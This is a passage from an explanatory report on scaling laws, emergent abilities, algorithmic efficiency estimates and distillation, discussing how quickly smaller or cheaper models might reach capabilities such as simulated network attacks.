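With q = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. Their best value for q was about 3.7, which makes the larger penalty dominate, so a model with too few parameters gains little from more text. Simply adding the penalties gave errors about three times as large. They fitted the formula to models of 60 to 271 million parameters, and it predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

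Small models become more attractive if the user can try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this to the Chinchilla formula and gave every model the same amount of compute to run, so a model a tenth the size got ten times as many attempts. The best choice shifted to much smaller models trained on much more text. The researchers trained such models and confirmed the result, although the models all had under a billion parameters and the tasks were simple.

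Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as in hacking. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three of ten. If those were their true success rates, four attempts with Kimi K3 would have a 34% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for a single attempt with Mythos Preview, and would probably cost less. On a defended network, though, each failed attempt could raise an alarm.

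### How a small fall in loss becomes a large rise in ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with any particular skill, so a model can get much better at one skill while its loss barely falls. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. That improvement lowers its average loss by only (ln 9)/1000, or about 0.002.

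Success rates also tend to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. For example, a hacking task might have a success rate of 1/(1 + e^(30(L − 1.9))), where L is the loss and I have invented the 30 and the 1.9 for illustration. The published formula gives a loss of 2.04 for a model with a tenth of Chinchilla's compute, and 1.94, 1.86 and 1.81 after three successive tenfold increases. Each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, while the success rate rises from 2% to 25%, 74% and 93%.

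In the same example, the small model trained on extra text has a loss of 1.96 and would succeed 15% of the time, compared with 25% for Chinchilla. A difference of 0.02 in loss therefore matters on the steep part of the curve.

Sardana and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. Across their 47 models, average accuracy on a wide range of tests followed loss closely, and equal reductions in loss brought larger gains in accuracy as loss got lower.

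Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures gains from scale by comparing models with people rather than by loss. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. The post roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by a little over one standard deviation of skill within a profession, which is about the difference between the median professional and the 84th percentile. The main evidence is that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The post describes itself as speculative, and exam results may not carry over to practical work. But if the estimate is even roughly right, an increase in scale that barely changes perplexity can still produce a large gain in skill by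 human standards.

Tasks with many steps magnify small improvements further. If a task has 32 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 72% of the time. A single mistake is less likely to ruin a real attack, because an attacker can often notice it and try something else.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

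In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. According to a summary of their results in *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026), models did little better than chance on modular arithmetic and MMLU below about 10²² FLOP of training compute, then improved sharply at around 10²³. It would be alarming if dangerous capabilities emerged this way, because a developer could train a slightly larger model and find that it had a skill nobody had prepared for.

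In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task requires a five-digit number and gives no credit for a partly correct one. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score on the task jumps from 3% to 59%. A measure that gives partial credit would show steady progress.

The scoring explains part of the phenomenon but probably not all of it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which performance jumped even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. In a cyberattack, an exploit that is 90% correct may do nothing, so danger can arrive abruptly even when the underlying skill has improved smoothly. Scoring with partial credit, as the critics propose, still gives a better chance of anticipating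 that danger.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well a 12-billion-parameter model would solve school mathematics problems from the results of models trained with less compute. They let the models make up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, which reveals skills too unreliable to show up in a single attempt. Forecasts from training compute became dependable only when the smaller training runs included some that used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. This finding is useful to a developer who trains a series of increasingly large models, but the study covered one family of models and 128 problems. It does not show that anyone could forecast a skill like hacking, which combines many abilities.

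The model size at which an ability appears can change. If the ability appears once loss is low enough, a smaller model trained on more text can acquire it too, as long as it can reach that loss.

### The argument that models will converge

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, conclude that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. They start from a simplified scaling law for models with a good balance of size and text:

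L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

Two hypothetical developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Better chips increase the compute a dollar buys 1.4-fold a year, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective each year. One developer keeps spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The other increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

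The big spender pulls ahead at first, but the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By year ten it has shrunk to about 0.09, even though the big spender's budget is then more than 300,000 times as large. The gap shrinks because both developers are approaching the same loss floor of 1.7, which leaves the leader less and less room to improve.

People who only want to run a model catch up faster than those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model someone can run on a fixed budget grows about ninefold a year. Since a balanced model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute to train, this growth quickly gives users access to the results of very large training runs.

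Evidence from 2025 was mixed on whether small models were catching up with large ones. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But when models were compared by number of parameters, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. Falling prices could therefore be due more to cheaper ways of running models than to small models catching up.

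The model also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in methods. If leading developers keep theirs secret, the small developer's effective compute grows more slowly and the gap lasts longer. The paper acknowledges the deeper problem that the floor exists because all the AI models are learning to predict the same human text. Reinforcement learning gives them other things to learn and has no obvious floor. GPT-4o and o3 showed that models can converge in loss while remaining far apart in ability.

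### Does the gap also shrink on long tasks?

Gundlach and colleagues consider tasks that require several correct answers in a row. They fit an S-curve to MMLU scores and raise the fitted score to the power of the number of answers. The more answers a task needs, the longer the big developer's advantage lasts, but it eventually disappears.

Whether it must disappear depends on what happens to errors as loss approaches its floor. A model that makes an error on a small fraction ε of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a model with a 1% error rate and 693 for one with a 0.1% error rate. On a test of single steps, the two models would score 99% and 99.9%, so they would seem to be converging even though one can handle tasks about ten times as long.

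If errors fall in proportion to the part of the loss above the floor, the leader in the two-developer example could handle tasks 1.9 times as long as its rival could when the gap in loss is widest, and 7 times as long after ten years, when that gap has more than halved. The advantage grows because it depends on the ratio between the two developers' distances from the floor, which keeps rising even as the difference between their losses shrinks. With an S-curve, some errors remain even at the floor, so both developers approach the same maximum task length and the leader's advantage fades.

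*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how model size affects performance on longer problems. The five models tested had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and were all distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They had to add up lists of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string contained an odd number of ones, and find an item in a list. The test used 100 problems of each length, up to 500 items.

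At every model size, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the length of the problem. For addition, the characteristic length of this decline was 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, so 47 times the parameters gave only 14 times the length. The fitted exponent was 0.69, which means that doubling the parameters multiplied the length by about 1.6. These returns diminish, but much more slowly than the gains in loss do.

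If success starts near 100% and falls towards zero at the fitted rates, the 70-billion-parameter model adds ten numbers correctly 97% of the time, and a model half its size does so 96% of the time. With 300 numbers, the figures are 44% and 27%. A tester who used only short problems would find almost no difference between the two models.

Smaller models can make up for some of this by trying repeatedly. Laber and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models needed fewer tokens for a correct answer, so the smallest model can make about 47 attempts with the compute the largest uses for one. If the attempts were independent and the right answer could be recognised, the smallest model would have a 66% chance of success on lists of 100 numbers, against 76% for a single attempt by the largest. On lists of 200, its chance would be about 2%, against 58%. The gap widens because each attempt's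 chance of success falls exponentially with list length, while the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the compute saved.

These are toy problems, and the five models differ in base model as well as size, so size may not explain all of the difference. Any of the models could add 500 numbers perfectly by writing a one-line program. Hacking agents also have tools, which can handle the mechanical steps and leave the model fewer chances to go wrong. Still, the results are good evidence that nearly equal performance on short tasks does not imply equal performance on long ones.

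Even if larger models kept a lasting lead on long tasks, cheaper models would still gain some dangerous capabilities, because the number of steps in a given attack doesn't grow as the best models improve. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack three months after Mythos Preview, even though it was still clearly weaker at hacking. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before cheap models catch up a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few large developers and those developers can learn to make powerful models safe. That window may be brief for a short attack. The larger developer's advantage could last much longer for attacks that need hundreds of reliable steps, or for a contest in which the defender also has a strong model.

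## How better training methods reduce the compute needed

The argument that models will converge was based on the assumption that better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year. That figure is one estimate of progress in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a method needs to reach a given capability. Other estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because they measure different things. The gain may also depend on how much compute a developer has, which would affect whether more efficient methods let small groups develop dangerous capabilities.

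Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024, and two years later better methods achieve the same result with a ninth of the compute. A developer who uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 then gets a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. That 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is the developer's effective compute, to which more computation contributed a factor of 4 and better methods a factor of 9. Another developer could now reproduce the 2024 model with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Pilz and colleagues call the benefit to the developer training the more capable model the performance effect, and the benefit to the one reproducing the 2024 model the access effect. The calculation assumes that the ninefold saving is the same for large and small training runs, and much of the recent dispute is about that assumption.

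### Where the savings come from

The biggest change in architecture was the transformer, introduced in 2017. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. Later changes to the transformer have mostly been smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates from published comparisons that the mixture-of-experts design used in Kimi K2 roughly halves the compute needed.

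Optimisers have improved too. The simplest one changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error, while Adam, long the standard choice, also adapts the step size for each parameter. Beren Millidge writes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a newer optimiser, Muon, has begun to replace Adam.

A developer can also save compute by dividing it better between model size and training text. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the switch to Chinchilla's proportions cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

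Better training text may have reduced the compute needed more than changes to the models did. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one recipe and one collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. Each model was trained with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers used a trained classifier to pick out the most useful text. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, the newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

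Together, the two gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period. That is well short of 44-fold, the product of the separate 12-fold and 3.7-fold savings, so separate savings don't simply multiply.

The relative contributions of better text and better recipes could be different in large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same passages many times, which can do more harm than including some mediocre material. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to the recipes keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a test on small models doesn't measure.

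### How fast methods have improved

To estimate the long-run rate, Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text grow exponentially over time:

L = E + A/(N e^(aY))^α + B/(D e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which training methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. Compute depends on the product of parameters and text, so if the effective amount of each doubles every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

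Their main result was that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, which gives the figure of 2.8-fold a year. The conference version of the paper gives a range of about 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. If the central trend held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be about 22,000-fold. But the researchers saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they cautioned that they had no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones.

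Part of the difficulty is that better methods and larger budgets arrived together. The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year are equally skilled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the paper's lead authors, accepts that this could be a serious error. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argues that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

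Loss also doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning and other training after the base model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Any one benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score follows an S-curve in the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, then found the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted all the scores.

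They then related capability to training compute C:

capability = k ln C + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three Meta families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because models in a family share nearly the same methods. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute efficiency therefore rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

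That estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold improvement a year, and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one. If compute seems to help less, the calculation attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no improvement to 50-fold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mainly uses a different measure, the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, this fell about 3.2-fold a year among open-weight models. Pooling this with three estimates of training efficiency gives 2.5-fold a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.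 Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year when reinforcement learning and similar training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The rate is probably several-fold a year, but the evidence can't support a precise figure.

### Catching up with a level already reached

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) took a series of scores on a general capability index and, for each score, identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how much the required compute fell each year. A weighted average across the scores was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold.

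The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it reasons at length before answering, so it makes up for some of the missing training compute by using more compute at inference.

One critic objected that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and later developers can easily match an inefficient model with less compute. Scher replied that removing the two models lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. At several scores that neither model affected, the rate was still 16-fold to 26-fold. The critic conceded the point about the two models but still thought the estimate too high, because newer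 models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks and to use long reasoning.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question, but the method is still fragile. Each line is fitted to only a handful of models, and the line for one score implies a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after Grok 3 and reached a similar score with apparently far less compute, by outside estimates, but that difference is too large to be a week's progress. The median is more reliable than the average because a few extreme slopes have little effect on it. Scher and the critic disagreed less about the future than about the method. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a further 20-fold reduction and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

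Catching up should be faster than advancing. The first developer to reach a capability level has to find out what works, while others can copy its published methods or at least know that the goal is achievable. They can also train on the first model's outputs, a form of distillation. The first model is also often inefficient. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

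In a made-up example, a developer reaches a new level of capability with methods half as efficient as the best available. Over the following year, the best methods become three times as efficient, and training on the first model's outputs cuts the compute needed by another factor of three. If these savings multiply, a newcomer can match the model with an eighteenth of the compute, although the best methods have improved only threefold. The leader cannot count on an eighteenfold gain in its own next model, because it has no stronger model to learn from.

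Catch-up rates are therefore suited to estimating how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing dangerous capability falls. The lower estimates are a better guide to how soon improved methods will produce a new one.

| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Patel and Han | Small models trained with methods and text from 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
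| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of 179 models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates pooled | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Epoch AI | Author's judgement, including later stages of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for the forecast |

### Savings that appear only at large scale

If training methods became 22,000 times as efficient, researchers should be able to list the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues, who include all three people who made the convergence argument, tried to do this with ablation experiments, changing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested optimisers, learning-rate schedules and several parts of the transformer's design. Most changes saved less than half the compute.

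At this small scale, moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer with all the improvements reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the individual results would have given 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better text and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total reduction stayed below 100-fold.

The researchers then checked whether the savings grew with scale. They trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. As compute increased, loss fell at almost the same rate for the two transformers, so those improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. Loss fell more slowly for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach one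 fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

Scaling laws explain why such a gap keeps growing. Suppose the part of the loss above its floor falls in proportion to 1/C^s with the old method and 1/C^t with the new one, where C is compute and t is larger than s. The new method then reaches the same loss with less compute, by a factor that grows in proportion to C^(1 − s/t), where C is the compute the old method would need. If s were 0.06 and t were 0.09, the factor would grow as the cube root of C, or tenfold with every thousandfold increase in C.

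Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers would cut the compute needed 352-fold, adopting Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size would cut it another 3.7-fold, and everything else would cut it 2.6-fold, for a combined reduction of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of the combined reduction, measured logarithmically because the savings multiply.

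The earlier figure of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times the one from this reconstruction, a gap the researchers think better data or many small innovations might explain. The real gap is probably wider, because the earlier figure covers only the nine years from 2014, while the new one covers eleven years from 2012. Over eleven years, a halving every 8 months would reduce the compute needed about 93,000-fold.

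The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. It reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM experiments, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would greatly change the result. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so the LSTM might do better with more tuning. The study did not test the effect of changing the training text, and the period it covers ends before the recent growth of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent methods would.

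Still, the experiments show that a yearly rate of efficiency progress can be misleading unless readers know what the new methods replaced. Mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, they stay twice as efficient, so their yearly progress is zero. The apparent improvement over LSTMs comes from using one old invention at ever larger scale.

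### What a developer with little compute gains

A small developer therefore gains much less from new methods than the headline estimates suggest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the period, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware that ten years of Moore's law would bring. Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year comes from models trained with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a 300,000th of what Kimi K2 used. Over five years, that rate would give a small developer a gain of less than tenfold, compared with more than 240-fold at the often-quoted rate of threefold a year.

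The compute needed to reproduce a demanding capability can still fall quickly. In the cube-root example, if the new method cuts the compute for one task tenfold, from 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10¹⁷, it cuts the compute for a task that needed 10²⁴ FLOP a thousandfold, to 10²¹. Someone with 10¹⁷ FLOP can now do the first task, but the harder one still takes 10,000 times the compute they have. A company with 10²² FLOP could not have done the harder task before and now easily can. So if a dangerous capability first appears in a very large training run, scale-dependent methods can quickly bring it within reach of many more companies while leaving it far out of reach of individuals who train their own models. Those individuals may still be able to download a model that someone else has trained.

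Small developers are also badly placed to discover such methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a researcher from the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An invention whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work at small scale but fail in large models.

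### How laboratories measure their own progress

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that scale-dependence distorts AI companies' own estimates of efficiency gains much less than it distorts long-run historical ones. He is concerned with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without additional hardware. If past efficiency gains came largely from growing compute, they would overstate what such systems could achieve with a fixed amount of compute.

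*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A company trains its best model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Using the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it calculates that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the efficiency gain looks 3.3-fold. But some of this gain may depend on the larger training run. To exclude that part, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

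The difference is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models. If companies compare each new model with a recent one, as Davidson guesses they do, their figures are distorted far less than a comparison of a modern transformer with an LSTM after a millionfold increase in compute. But if a company overstated every year's gain by the same third, the error would compound to about 18-fold over ten years. Davidson's point is therefore compatible with the large historical effect.

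Davidson's argument is less reassuring for someone with a small budget. A method that keeps most of its advantage when a company reduces a training run from 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP could still lose nearly all of it at 10¹⁹. In another of his invented examples, mixture of experts reduces the compute needed fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10²⁰.

Companies could settle much of this by publishing how their newest methods perform at several scales, but they have commercial reasons not to. Anthropic let METR, an evaluation organisation, examine its internal research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in a model of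 whether a software intelligence explosion will happen, more than all the model's other inputs combined.

The published estimates of algorithmic efficiency may also already be out of date, because nearly all of them rest on models from before early 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall faster. OpenAI recently released the losses of 13 base models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Loss alone does not show how much of this acceleration came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

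## How compression makes small models capable

Better training methods lower the cost of building a capable model, while compression starts from an existing model and produces a smaller or cheaper one that keeps much of its ability. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, and pruning removes parameters. Kembery lists all three as routes to small models with advanced capabilities, but warns that progress could hit unknown limits.

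### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A small image classifier (the student) can learn more from each picture if it tries to match the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) gives to every label, as well as the correct label. Ordinary training labels contain only the right answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argue in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities of wrong answers also contain a lot of information about how a model generalises. In their example, a model shown a picture of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one.

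A good teacher is usually so confident that its small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues softened them. A network first computes a score z for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. If the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 8, 4 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At T = 4 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can easily learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

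The student learns by reducing a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = λT² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + (1 − λ) × (−ln q_correct)

In the first term, p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both softened with the same T. The second term is the ordinary error on the correct label, with T = 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave the second term much less weight. The factor T² compensates for softening, which reduces the first term's effect on the parameters by a factor of about T².

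"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made only 74. In another test, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. It answered "3" too rarely at first, but after a correction for this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

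In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens.

### Learning from a teacher's written answers

A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can use its text instead. The teacher answers a large set of questions, the developer keeps the good answers, and the student trains on them as ordinary text. Customers of a closed model can do this too, which is why American companies and Chinese developers are in dispute over it. In a related case, according to Kembery, Microsoft's Phi models trained partly on textbook-style questions that GPT-3.5 had generated, and they matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters on benchmarks.

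A model can even learn from another model by accident. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 base model on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding any synthetic text. But its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

Written answers are especially useful when the teacher is a reasoning model, because they can show all of its working, including checks and corrected mistakes. DeepSeek made one such model, R1, by applying reinforcement learning to V3. R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek then used R1 to produce 800,000 sample answers and trained six smaller open models on them. These came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning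 to these students.

This took far less computing than making the teacher. By the 6ND rule, pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the 32-billion-parameter student would have taken about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a percent as much, even if every sample answer had filled the 32,768-token limit and the student had gone through them all three times. Creating the datasets of answers took about 5,000 GPU-hours, worth $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes, while the main reinforcement learning run on V3 cost about $202,000.

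### DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning

To test whether the students could have learned to reason without a teacher, DeepSeek took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model it had used for distillation and instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 is a mixed set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond asks graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench uses programming-contest problems.

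| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Distillation from R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
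| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Distillation from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Distillation from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not a reasoning model | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on all four tests, by almost 26 points on AIME, even though the model trained with reinforcement learning made more than five million attempts at questions in total, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step. That is more than six times the number of answers used to train the distilled model.

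Part of the explanation is probably how DeepSeek's reinforcement learning works. The model attempts each question 16 times, and the training reinforces the attempts that did better than the average. If all 16 fail, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing about solving that question. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, all 16 fail 85% of the time. If the model is instead trained on a teacher's worked solution to the same question, it can learn from every token.

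Early experiments at DeepSeek fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning consistently failed to improve AIME results for a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. But size isn't the only factor. In another experiment in the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the standard version.

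The comparison is convincing about DeepSeek's own training run, but it doesn't establish how far reinforcement learning can take a small model. It involved one main base model and one training recipe, and the company was testing its own models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) still attributes the result to DeepSeek's report. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months later, is a reason for caution. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a product of reinforcement learning rather than distillation. In data that Epoch AI collected, it scored below DeepSeek's distilled model on GPQA Diamond (59% against 62%) but above it on MMLU-Pro (76% against 74%) and on a general index (48 against 41). A better recipe may have closed most of the gap between reinforcement learning and distillation, although QwQ-32B's training data may also have contained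 other models' answers.

DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that "advancing beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### When a teacher is worth paying for

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation saves compute overall. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, pretraining each student on its teacher's probabilities, and fitted a formula for the student's loss. The teacher's size and training text affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so two teachers of very different sizes but equal loss were equally good.

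If the compute budget must also cover training the teacher, training directly on text always gives a better student. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, a student trained directly on text does at least as well. Distillation can therefore get a model to a given loss more efficiently, but a model of the same size could reach that loss without it, given enough text and compute.

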